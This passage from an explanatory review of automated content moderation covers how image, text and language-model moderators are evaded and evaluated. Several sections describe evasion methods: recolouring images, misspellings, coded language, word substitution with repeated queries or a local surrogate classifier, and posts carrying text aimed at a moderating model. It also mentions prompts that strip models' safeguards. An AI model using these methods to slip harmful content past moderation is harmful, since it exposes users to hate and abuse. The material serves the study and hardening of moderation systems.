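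The three companies are harder to compare because their services return results in different forms. OpenAI's returns a yes or no along with its scores, Amazon's returns a list of labels, and Google's rates each category from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers counted a picture as flagged if Amazon's service returned any label, or if Google's rated a relevant category at least "likely". A customer could choose other cut-offs and get other success rates. But the choice of cut-off probably does not explain Amazon's poor result, because an altered picture passed only if Amazon's service returned no labels.

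The study used the similarity formula, not human viewers, to judge whether people could still recognize the altered pictures, so this result is less certain than the study suggests. That hardly matters for the colour changes, but it might for heavy noise and blur.

Judging a service also requires knowing its recall. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured this on 1,500 AI-generated pictures labelled by people. Nobody had altered the pictures to get them past a classifier.

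| | OpenAI precision | OpenAI recall | Amazon precision | Amazon recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 98.2% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 70.7% |
| Violence | 93.4% | 68.6% | 93.7% | 63.4% |
| Self-harm | 93.3% | 14.9% | 17.5% | 64.9% |

OpenAI's service missed about 70% of the sexual pictures even when no one was trying to evade it. If the strongest colour change worked as often on these pictures as it did on the pornographic set, it would lower recall only from 30% to 28%. For pictures like these, failing to detect unaltered images is a much bigger problem than that colour change.

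The same service had flagged 91% of the pornographic pictures, and the difference likely has several causes. Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted even mildly sexual pictures as harmful. AI-generated pictures may also be unlike those the service learned from. Much of the difference likely comes from the threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5. When a sexual picture and a non-sexual one are picked at random from their set, OpenAI's service gives the sexual one the higher score 92% of the time. For self-harm the figure is 95%. A lower threshold would therefore catch many more harmful pictures, but with lower precision. Precision would also be lower on most real platforms at any given threshold, because sexual pictures are far rarer there than in this set, where they make up about 12%.

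In both studies, OpenAI's service is weakest on self-harm and strongest on violence, and Amazon's catches more unaltered sexual pictures than OpenAI's does. Amazon's 44% therefore means that recolouring disrupts its classifier more than OpenAI's, not that its classifier is worse overall.

None of this measures what happens on a whole platform, which can also match uploads against known pictures, check the caption and the account's history, and respond to user reports. A picture that gets past one classifier may therefore still be removed, but these checks only help where the platform uses them. *Pay-to-Play*, an investigation by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that Meta removed sexually explicit pictures when ordinary accounts posted them but approved the same pictures, unaltered, as paid advertisements. The advertisements had more than 8 million impressions in the EU in a year.

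### Memes, hidden symbols and video

Some harmful pictures are hard to classify even when nobody has disguised them. In a meme, the words and the picture may each be harmless alone. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example "love the way you smell today", which becomes an insult on a picture of a skunk. Software that scores the words and the picture separately would give both a low score for harm.

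Meta's Hateful Memes benchmark, published in 2020, tests whether a classifier uses a meme's picture and words together. It includes harmless versions of hateful memes, made by changing only the picture or only the words. A classifier that relies on the words alone will give the same answer for a hateful meme and a harmless one with the same words, so it must get one of them wrong.

Alecci and colleagues ran OpenAI's service on 11,605 of these memes. It flagged 11.5% of them, and the strongest colour change switched the result to "safe" for 21% of the flagged memes. This is weak evidence about memes whose meaning depends on words and picture together, although they present it as a finding about such memes. They submitted the memes as images, but by their own account the service's hate category applies only to text inputs. They left hateful pictures out of their *UnsafeBench* test for this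 reason. The service presumably flagged the memes for something else, such as violence or nudity.

*Beyond Hate* (2026) argues that judging memes requires models that process words and pictures jointly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined the justifications that several such models gave for their verdicts on memes. The models tended to overlook context and irony and to give too much weight to certain keywords. Sometimes they reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, so their accuracy overstates how well they understand memes.

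Commercial moderation services can miss hate symbols even when the symbols are undisguised and the picture alone conveys the meaning. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several services on 23 undisguised hateful words and 39 images of undisguised hate symbols. OpenAI's service flagged one word and one symbol. Google's flagged no words and six symbols, and the better of two Microsoft services flagged five words and 17 symbols. Yet GPT-4o, the general-purpose model on which OpenAI says it built its moderation service, recognized all 62 when the researchers asked it directly. OpenAI's service therefore probably flagged so few because of what it is set up to report, not because the underlying model couldn't recognize them.

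The researchers then tested AI-generated scenes with the same words and symbols blended into them. People noticed the hidden message at once in 1,031 of the 1,571 pictures. Each moderation classifier flagged at most a quarter of the pictures, and each general-purpose model flagged at most about a tenth. The models described the scenery and missed the larger pattern, even when it was only a digit. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3% to 70% when the researchers first processed the pictures to bring out the pattern. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

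Harm in a video can also be spread over time or between the sound and the images. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of current video moderation, because each part can seem harmless when checked separately. *HarmVideoBench* (2026), co-written by researchers at TikTok's owner ByteDance, tested 19 models on 1,379 videos, with three multiple-choice questions about each. The questions tested whether a model understood why a video was harmful, not just whether it flagged the video. The researchers' base model averaged 61.7%. Their method, which retrieves background information when the model seems to need it, raised the average to 84.4%. Missing context probably explains many of the original errors, but the researchers designed the method around this benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other videos.

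## Text classifiers and disguised language

Text is harder to alter unnoticed than a picture. An attacker can shift every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, but letters can't be changed by tiny amounts, and readers can see when one is replaced. Attackers therefore look for changes that people will notice but ignore. There are many of these, because the classifier receives text in a form that leaves out much of what readers use.

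### From text to score

The software first splits a text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of words and word fragments. A common word is normally one token, while a rarer word such as "gardeners" might be split into "garden" and "ers". The classifier looks up a list of numbers for each token, and a neural network adjusts each list to reflect the tokens around it. As in an image classifier, a small head then turns the result into a score.

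Misspelling a familiar insult replaces its usual token with a few fragments. The training data may contain no post labelled hateful in which those fragments appear together, so they add little to the classifier's score. A reader still recognizes the word from its shape, sound and context. Tokens don't encode how text looks on the screen. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* tested thirteen moderation systems, which detected harmful text less than 1% of the time, although more than 86% of readers recognized it.

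Older classifiers often worked with whole words and replaced any word outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" marker. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) found that one classifier had learned to treat this marker as a sign of harmless text. This helped it correctly classify 89% of offensive but non-hateful tweets, compared with 23% to 40% for four other classifiers. On average, over 40% of the words in each of these tweets were outside its vocabulary. Such a classifier will give almost any insult a lower hate score if it is misspelled.

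Other classifiers process short runs of characters. A misspelled word still shares most of these runs with the original, which explains why Gröndahl and colleagues found these classifiers consistently harder to mislead.

### Kinds of disguise

Misspellings, look-alike symbols and odd spacing disguise text by changing its characters. Other disguises replace whole words, usually the few that contribute most to the classifier's score. This loses some of the writer's meaning, since a milder synonym weakens an insult.

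A paraphrase rewrites the whole sentence and can avoid every word that the classifier has learned to flag. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tested moderation systems on hostility worded to comply with platform policies and found that they failed to detect it. Readers can understand such a text by following its argument to the conclusion, without decoding anything.

A writer can lower a classifier's score for a hateful sentence by adding harmless words, which leave the sentence unchanged and which a reader just ignores. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a score with the usual S-shaped function. A hateful sentence with a total of 2 scores 0.88. If the writer adds harmless words whose weights total −2.5, the total falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38.

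A community with a coded vocabulary agrees to use one expression for another, and outsiders may see nothing unusual. Researchers call this algospeak when the purpose is to get past moderation software. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a cycle in which platforms ban terms, users invent replacements, and some of the meaning moves into pictures and sound. Sometimes the coded term is an ordinary word, which a platform could not ban without removing many innocent posts.

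*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues, 2024) found coded eating-disorder hashtags alongside mainstream ones on TikTok, so people outside the community who search for the mainstream terms may come across harmful posts.

These categories overlap. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,737 coded expressions from TikTok and Bluesky into 11 classes, based on how a reader recovers the intended meaning. About 15% of the expressions belonged to more than one class.

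Every disguise also risks confusing the people it is meant for. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express what the writer is trying to maximize as a product:

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

Here d is how heavily the writer alters the text, U is the share of readers who still understand it, and D is the chance that the classifier flags it. With invented numbers, a light alteration that 95% of readers understand and the classifier flags 80% of the time gives U × (1 − D) = 0.19. A moderate alteration, understood by 70% of readers and flagged 30% of the time, gives 0.49. A heavy one, understood by 15% and flagged 5% of the time, gives only 0.14 because few readers can understand it.

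Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered each in seven ways at five strengths. They then tested whether seven language models could flag the 700 results and recover the original words. Code words hid the statements best and were the hardest to decode. GPT-4o-mini decoded a single code word only about 40% of the time, and at the second-highest strength it missed 80% of the statements. Respelling hardly hid the statements. Even at the highest strength, GPT-4o-mini flagged more than 80% of statements with one common kind of respelling.

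This study used language models in place of human readers. Its results probably understate how useful code words are, because people who already share a code have no trouble understanding it.

### How common disguise is

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines posts about otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. The study's language-model classifier identified 4,013 distinct toxic expressions on the Chinese network Weibo and 606 on Reddit. Slang, abbreviation or substitution appeared in 39.9% of the Weibo expressions and 22.8% of the Reddit ones.

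Zhang and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the count excludes posts that their classifier missed. But the figures could also overstate deliberate evasion, since most of the expressions are slang and memes, which people use for many reasons. Substituting characters to hide a word accounted for only 5.0% of the expressions on Weibo and 0.3% on Reddit. The percentages also count each distinct expression once, however many posts contain it, so they do not measure the share of toxic posts that use disguised language.

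Many people use coded language for harmless reasons. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) describes users who avoid ordinary words for death, guns and sex because they believe platforms keep a secret list of banned words. Firoozfar and colleagues add that coded language lets vulnerable people discuss sensitive subjects. Detecting coded language therefore does not establish a violation, and a person or another system has to judge what the writer meant.

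Coded language is difficult even to detect. Firoozfar and colleagues had people label 2,000 posts, of which 44.8% contained coded language. This figure doesn't measure how common coded language is, because they had deliberately included extra posts with likely code terms. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 60% of the coded posts when given only brief instructions and four examples. With a description of the 11 classes, it caught 77% but wrongly flagged 10% of the uncoded posts, up from 7%. Two conventional classifiers trained on such posts caught 51% and 63%.

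If only 1% of a platform's posts were coded, the better GPT-5.4 result would mean a precision of about 7%, so only about 7% of flagged posts would actually be coded. Firoozfar and colleagues sensibly recommend this kind of detection for early screening rather than automatic removal.

### Early attacks on toxicity classifiers

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers and attacked them by changing characters, altering spacing and adding harmless words. All seven were vulnerable. A combination of two attacks completely defeated the word-based classifiers and badly weakened the character-based ones. It also substantially lowered the scores from Perspective, a widely used Google service that rates how toxic a comment is.

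The classifiers were unreliable even without an attack. The two-class classifiers had F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.86 on the kind of data they were trained on, but only 0.11 to 0.51 on other hate-speech datasets. Perspective was also very sensitive to swearing. Adding one swearword to a friendly compliment raised its toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.82.

*On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) concentrates on substituted words because spelling correction can undo many simple character changes. The simulated attacker practised on one classifier and then tried the altered tweets on others. Before the attacks, the four strongest classifiers, including Perspective, caught 61% to 69% of the offensive tweets. The attacks lowered this by 11 to 46 percentage points, and half of them lowered it by at least 24. The paper reports these detection rates as accuracy,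 but they are recall because they cover only offensive tweets.

### Machine-written hate and automated campaigns

A language model can write hateful posts in bulk, and another program can then alter them until classifiers no longer flag them. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested both steps in *HATEBENCH*. They had six language models write about 34 identity groups, with and without prompts that disable the models' safeguards. After discarding refusals, they had 7,838 texts, of which they labelled 3,641 as hateful, and they ran eight classifiers on the whole set.

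The best three of the eight classifiers at detecting machine-written hate were the open-source TweetHate, with an F1 score of 0.86, OpenAI's moderation service (0.85) and an open-source classifier from Meta (0.83). Perspective scored 0.82. All eight did worse on a comparison set of human-written posts, where Perspective's F1 was 0.68, so machine-written hate was not especially hard to detect.

But results varied with the model that wrote the text. Perspective's F1 was 0.88 for texts by GPT-3.5 and 0.62 for texts by the newer GPT-4. The drop came from false positives, although Shen and colleagues conclude that classifiers may be unable to identify hate from more capable models. In their data, Perspective correctly passed only 46% of the non-hateful GPT-4 texts, which together with the F1 score implies that it still caught about 98% of the hateful ones. GPT-4 swore in 53% of its non-hateful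 texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective had the same trouble with swearwords that Gröndahl and colleagues had noticed in classifiers years before.

The campaign tests began with 120 hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate had all flagged. Shen and colleagues altered the texts with five automatic methods, then themselves checked a sample to see whether the altered texts were still as hateful towards the same group. The table shows three of the methods.

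| | Perspective | OpenAI | TweetHate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changed characters: attack success rate | 78% | 73% | 76% |
| Changed characters: still hateful | 76% | 88% | 81% |
| Substituted words: attack success rate | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Substituted words: still hateful | 73% | 93% | 86% |
| Paraphrase: attack success rate | 82% | 94% | 83% |
| Paraphrase: still hateful | 35% | 44% | 39% |

The success rates for paraphrase overstate how often it evades moderation, because more than half of the paraphrased texts were no longer hateful and a classifier should pass those. The paraphrases came from a small language model, and a better one might preserve more of the meaning. Word substitution is the more serious threat. A version of this attack that kept closer to the original meaning still succeeded 85% to 96% of the time, and at least 95% of the sampled results remained hateful.

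Word substitution works well because a classifier's score depends on few words. When Shen and colleagues removed words one at a time, the most influential were often names of groups or belittling adjectives. Finding these words took many attempts, and most attacks needed more than 100 queries per text.

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a local copy of the classifier and practising on it, then submitting each text to the real classifier only once. In these tests the success rate fell to between 21% and 51%, depending on the target and the copy. Making the copy also required the real classifier's answers on about 5,800 texts in the main experiment.

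### An audit of a live filter

Anyone could either download or query each of these classifiers, but the filters that platforms run on their own users are much harder to test. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) looked at the 43 largest platforms for user-generated content and found that only Reddit and Twitch offered both a private space for testing and suitable moderation tools. They chose Twitch, a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat beside the video. Its AutoMod filter holds back suspect messages, and each streamer sets how strict it is.

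The researchers set up streams that only their team could see, to avoid exposing viewers to hateful messages. One program posted messages in the chat, another recorded which ones appeared, and a third received Twitch's notices of what AutoMod had held and why. The team sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets, with the filters for discrimination and slurs at the strictest setting.

| Dataset | Contents | Recall | Permitted messages flagged |
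|---|---|---:|---:|
| SBIC | Real comments | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Synthetic, designed to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Synthetic, implicit hate | 7% | 2% |
| IHC | Real, implicit hate | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed nearly all implicit hate, which works through stereotypes and insinuation, usually without slurs. The SBIC result is more surprising because the researchers counted a comment as hateful only if it had the highest possible offensiveness rating. On DynaHate, AutoMod did no better than chance, flagging hateful and permitted messages at the same rate. Language models given Twitch's written guidelines caught 72% to 86% of hateful messages, though moderating live chat also requires almost instant decisions.

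The researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group in each message with a slur for the same group. AutoMod then blocked all 110, so the slur alone made the difference.

This reliance on particular words also causes false positives. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive terms when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way or as an endearment. The researchers had GPT-4o put 20 sensitive phrases into inoffensive statements, including educational and empowering ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Because every statement contained a phrase chosen for its sensitivity, these rates don't apply to educational messages in general, but they do show that AutoMod took almost no account of how a phrase was used.

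A user who knows how the filter works can exploit this. The researchers had GPT-4o make small changes to 50 sensitive phrases while keeping their meaning. AutoMod caught all 50 in their normal form, but under some kinds of change its recall fell to 4%. It did much better on a few very common slurs, catching every kind of change but one, perhaps because Twitch had prepared for variants of those words in particular.

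AutoMod also seems to judge each message alone, since it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not the researchers mixed them with 100 harmless ones. Some other messages appeared in neither the chat nor AutoMod's notices. Most of these contained specific slurs, so the researchers suspect that an undocumented filter removes them before they reach AutoMod.

### From the laboratory to the platform

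Laboratory attacks often produce text that people would not write. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) examined the altered offensive words generated by one standard attack meant to imitate human typing errors. Only 51.6% of them were used by at least 50 people on Reddit, and only 7.1% appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. Human moderators could easily spot the altered words that people do not normally use.

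This does not make real users less inventive than the software. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) gathered more than 2 million word forms written by people, mainly from Reddit and Twitter. A classifier that resists the standard attacks may still fail on spellings that are common online. ("Making classifiers harder to evade" covers the attempts to fix this.)

Like many of the image attacks, those in *HateBench* needed classifier scores and repeated attempts, which a platform's users rarely get. Twitch repeatedly banned the auditors' accounts even though the auditors kept to its limits on posting speed, and they had to create 30 developer accounts to finish. They suspect that anti-fraud measures caused the bans. If so, Twitch was responding to the accounts' behavior, while its text filter let most of the hateful messages through.

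User reports can also catch disguised posts. Rusert and colleagues collected 13 million deleted tweets and excluded those that any of four classifiers labelled offensive. They think the remaining 8.5 million include offensive tweets that users or human moderators had flagged. But Twitter users also delete their own tweets for many reasons, so this number does not measure how many offensive tweets the classifiers missed or people caught.

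User reports are least dependable where coded language works best, because the readers who understand a post often agree with it. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) followed far-right videos built around popular sounds on TikTok and found that very few hateful ones disappeared, even when the hate was explicit in the text or audio. The study suggests this may be because TikTok relies on users to flag such videos.

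As with images, success against one classifier does not show how much disguised text stays up on a platform. Several of the tests also used Perspective API and will be impossible to repeat after 31 December 2026, which its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

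## Large language models as moderators

A language-model moderator is a large language model that is given the written policy along with a post and determines whether the post breaks the policy. The classifiers described so far learn only from labelled examples and are not given the policy. In the Twitch audit, language-model moderators caught far more hateful messages than Twitch's own filter did.

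The main attraction of a language-model moderator is that a platform can change its rules quickly by editing the policy. With a conventional classifier, it has to label new examples and retrain, and it often cannot afford to relabel the old ones. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends language-model moderators for harms that are new or changing, and for rules with too few examples to train on. A video-game forum, for example, could write a rule about discussing cheating without first collecting thousands of such posts.

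The model can also use context, such as earlier messages in a thread, if the platform includes them in the input. It can read many languages but may not moderate equally well in all of them. OpenAI tested its moderation models in 14 languages on exam questions, which provides little evidence of how they apply a policy.

### From policy to decision

Platforms' policies are long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words for Bluesky and 26,000 for Meta, including definitions, the reasons behind the rules, and detailed instructions with exceptions. A typical system gets from this text to a decision in five steps:

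1. Staff turn the policy into a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do.
2. Software adds the post and marks it off from the policy.
3. The model gives a label, often after reasoning in writing. Some systems also ask for a short explanation and a confidence rating.
4. Software reads the label and removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a reviewer.
5. Policy experts label a sample of posts themselves, and staff revise the prompt where the model's decisions differ from theirs.

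When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. However, wordier descriptions of the same rules gave the lowest accuracy in a test reported in *Policy-as-Prompt*, while adding new facts and examples generally improved it.

A platform can also give the model past decisions instead of detailed rules. With ten examples per label, Google's Gemini 3.5 did about as well as with the full policy, but each decision cost 2.7 times as much.

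### An open model and its limits

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a pair of text-only models that anyone can download and run with their own policy. It was still a standard comparison a year later, when *Iris Content Guard* (2026) tested a new moderation model against it. OpenAI developed this method for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. Human labels therefore still influence such a model, even if the platform using it supplies none.

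OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was right 46.3% of the time in a test with several policies at once. An answer counted as right only if the model judged the text correctly under every policy, so the figure understates its accuracy on individual policies. OpenAI does not say how many policies there were, but if there were ten and errors were independent, about 93% accuracy on each would give the same result. GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 43.2% on the test.

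OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run easily on everything a platform receives, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it.

### Screening first

To address the second limit, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out posts that might break a rule and runs the larger model only on those. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing for some of its recent launches.

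With Bluesky's full policy, Gemini 3.5 cost Majumdar and colleagues about 1.2 cents per post. At that price, the imaginary platform from the first section would pay about $12 million a day to check all of its billion posts, but only about $70,000 to check the 5.9 million that its classifier flags.

Screening also improves precision. If the language model catches 90% of the rule-breaking posts it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the permitted ones, precision rises from 15% to about 76%. But recall falls from 90% to 81%, because the second model can drop posts that the first one caught and cannot add any. The arrangement also keeps the small classifier's weakness to adversarial inputs, since a post disguised well enough to pass the first check never reaches the better model.

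### Tests against human moderators

The most direct comparison of models with trained staff is *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), from Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. It used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, divided equally among three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and children's content, which some advertisers must avoid. Professional reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video. The models received the same footage, with the policy broken into yes-or-no questions, and a single "yes" flagged the video. The models were scored against the reviewers' labels, and a senior colleague checked a sample of those labels to measure the reviewers' own accuracy.

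| | Precision | Recall | Cost per video |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human reviewers | 98% | 97% | 65 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 3.8 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 1.8 cents |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 28 cents |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 85% | 1.7 cents |

Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more of the risky videos than the reviewers did, at about a seventeenth of the cost. But its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the safe videos, compared with about 2% for the reviewers. More than half the videos in this test were risky. On a platform where few are, those false positives would matter much more than one extra point of recall. Some of the mistakes were crude. For example, two models flagged a lawn-care company's video for drugs because its title contained the phrase "grass dealer". The models, all of which are now old, also did worse in languages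 other than English.

Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on 4,000 Bluesky posts, using Bluesky's policy. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the researchers also used those of an outside supplier whose software does some of Bluesky's labelling. Two of the researchers labelled every post and a third settled disagreements, though none was an expert moderator. The table gives the results for 1,000 posts drawn at random, the most realistic part of the test. Shieldstral is a policy-reading model from the French company Mistral.

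| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Shieldstral (open-weight) | 7% | 96% |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% |

Only 2.7% of these posts broke the rules, so a single post changes recall by about four percentage points. This makes the ranking of the top models uncertain, but it doesn't affect the finding that Shieldstral flags far too many posts. It flagged 34% of the random posts, while the general Mistral model used for comparison flagged 10%. Training a model specifically to follow policies evidently doesn't guarantee better moderation.

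The table also does not show that the models judge posts better than Bluesky's moderators do. The models saw every post, whereas Bluesky's staff can only judge posts that reach them, and any post they never saw counts as a miss. A fairer test of judgement is the set of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled. On these posts, the researchers agreed with Bluesky about 83% of the time, and the models' precision was 87% or 88%. Even this small advantage may have arisen because the researchers and the models worked from the same published rules, while Bluesky's moderators had their own.

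*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with people on 3,306 Bluesky posts, using one-sentence rules against rudeness, intolerance and threats. For rudeness, the models agreed 84% to 91% of the time with Bluesky's moderators and the two researchers who labelled posts, about as often as those people agreed with one another (83% to 92%).

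The study's recall figures, 72% to 98% depending on the model and rule, are less informative about difficult posts because they cover only posts on which all three human judgements agreed. Microsoft's hosting service also blocked hundreds of posts before they reached the commercial models, and the researchers counted each blocked post as flagged. Microsoft's filter therefore made some of the decisions credited to GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

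Pinterest's account of its own system, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, reports that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human review and is about 15 times faster, at comparable quality. This agrees with Zefr's figures on cost, but it is a company's report on software it chose to adopt. ("What happened when platforms relied more on automation" covers Meta's company-wide adoption and its own test results.)

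### Same rules, different verdicts

A moderator should reach the same decision when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning, but language models often don't. *Policy-as-Prompt* tested GPT-4o-mini on sorting 2,115 requests to a music service under two versions of a policy, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing. Accuracy was 78.90% with the first and 78.97% with the second, but the two versions produced different answers for some of the same requests. Two versions that are each wrong about 21% of the time could disagree on as many as 42% of requests if their errors fell on different requests.

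Even a minor change to the prompt can alter a smaller model's decisions. *Safety-Flag* swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in a multiple-choice prompt. On one set of ethical questions, the swap raised the share of harmful items that Google's small Gemma 2 model missed from 6% to 46%, while its false-positive rate fell from 26% to 4%. A platform that tested the model with one layout and deployed it with the other would have badly misjudged its error rates.

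Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, separated the effect of wording from ordinary randomness. They had models judge whether AI agents had acted safely under a written policy, then rewrote the policy in ways that three people certified as equivalent. Their measure was:

Excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change when the same prompt is run again

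The most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions to the front of the policy. It produced excess flip rates of 6.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.6, the one frontier-scale model in the study, had no excess flips, but it gave contradictory answers in 6.3% of pairs of runs with identical prompts.

In Weng and colleagues' study, switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the models' verdicts, almost all in the expected direction. Cosmetic rewrites had a far smaller effect, so the figures don't support their conclusion that models react about as strongly to both. The models do follow the policy, but with an error that depends on its wording. Neumann, Turk and Wyss (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, are right that rules in a prompt cannot fully control what a model does.

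Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning can reverse a model's verdict even on clear cases. Weng and colleagues used cases that people had labelled as clear or ambiguous, and found that 18% to 43% of the flips were on clear cases and followed an equivalent rewrite. In one, an agent had refused a plainly illegal request, and the verdict reversed when an exception unrelated to the request moved to the front of the policy. The overall flip rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases. They also studied records of agents' actions, so the rates may differ for social-media posts.

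When a platform uses its written policy as a model's prompt, an editor who tidies up the wording may change moderation decisions without intending to. *Policy-as-Prompt* recommends recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it, because it is otherwise hard to tell whether a bad decision came from the policy, its wording or the model.

### Stated reasons and text addressed to the model

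A language model can explain its decision and cite a rule, while a conventional classifier gives only a score. The explanation may be wrong even when the decision is right, as happened with some of the memes discussed earlier. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given.

Majumdar and colleagues asked two open models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions. About 40% of the 177 rules were never cited by either model. The models tended to cite more similar rules when they agreed on a label than when they disagreed. This suggests that the citations are related to the decisions, but a model that decided first and then looked for a suitable rule would produce the same pattern. The policy rewrites are a better test of what drives a decision. If moving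 an irrelevant exception changes the verdict, the order of the clauses was part of the cause, and an explanation that cites only the rules omits it. A user can still use such an explanation to contest the decision, but should not assume that it describes how the model reached that decision.

Unlike conventional classifiers, language models are also vulnerable to posts that include text addressed to the model to influence its decision, because the model receives both the policy and the post as text. *Iris Content Guard* tried to reduce this kind of confusion by keeping the policy in a separate part of the prompt and stating the task twice, but did not report how much this helped.

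OpenAI tested a related problem in a chat setting, where a user's message tried to make the model break an instruction from its operator. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. The general models they were built from did better, at 78% and 64%. Training a model to apply policies therefore need not make it better at ignoring instructions from the wrong source. OpenAI does not recommend the gpt-oss-safeguard models for chat, so these figures do not measure how often attacks on a moderation system would succeed.

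### When human labels are the standard

Claims that a model "beats humans" depend on who decides the right answers. Suppose a reviewer labels 90% of posts correctly, and researchers use those labels as the standard. A model that is always right will score 90%, while a model that matches every one of the reviewer's labels, including the mistakes, will score 100%.

Zefr's comparison has a mild form of this problem. The senior colleague checked only a sample, so some of the reviewers' mistakes probably remained in the labels and counted against any model that got those videos right. In one mistake that the check caught, the reviewers had mislabelled a video about a fictional serial killer, which every model had correctly placed under death and injury. But the remaining mistakes can't explain the whole gap between the reviewers and the models. Judging by their scores, the reviewers were wrong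 about roughly 3% of videos, while Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with the labels on about 11%. Even if the model was right every time a label was wrong, it made errors on at least 8%.

Labels from several reviewers make a better standard than a single label. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time. A fourth reviewer of the same quality would match the majority on only about 88% of posts, so a model that matched it on 92% could fairly be said to beat an individual reviewer. That model would still not be more accurate than the panel, and agreement with the panel cannot show that any model is.

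The arithmetic doesn't hold when reviewers make the same mistakes, for example because none of them knows a slang term or because the policy is misleading. More labels from similar people won't correct those mistakes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, acknowledges that its majority-vote standard puts models at a disadvantage if their threshold for hate speech differs from the annotators'. The six annotators all lived in Germany and were mostly white, and a more varied group might also have applied a different threshold.

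Expert panels can settle what a platform means by its own policy. At Pinterest, the company's policy specialists set the correct labels, and they find that the model's false positives are usually close to the line, seldom plainly harmless. Once specialists have measured the model's error rates on a representative sample, Pinterest can also correct its estimate of how common violations are:

Corrected rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

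If the model labels 0.19% of views as violating, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the corrected rate is about 0.1%. Just over half of the apparent violations are false positives. The correction works for the total but doesn't identify which posts the model mislabeled.

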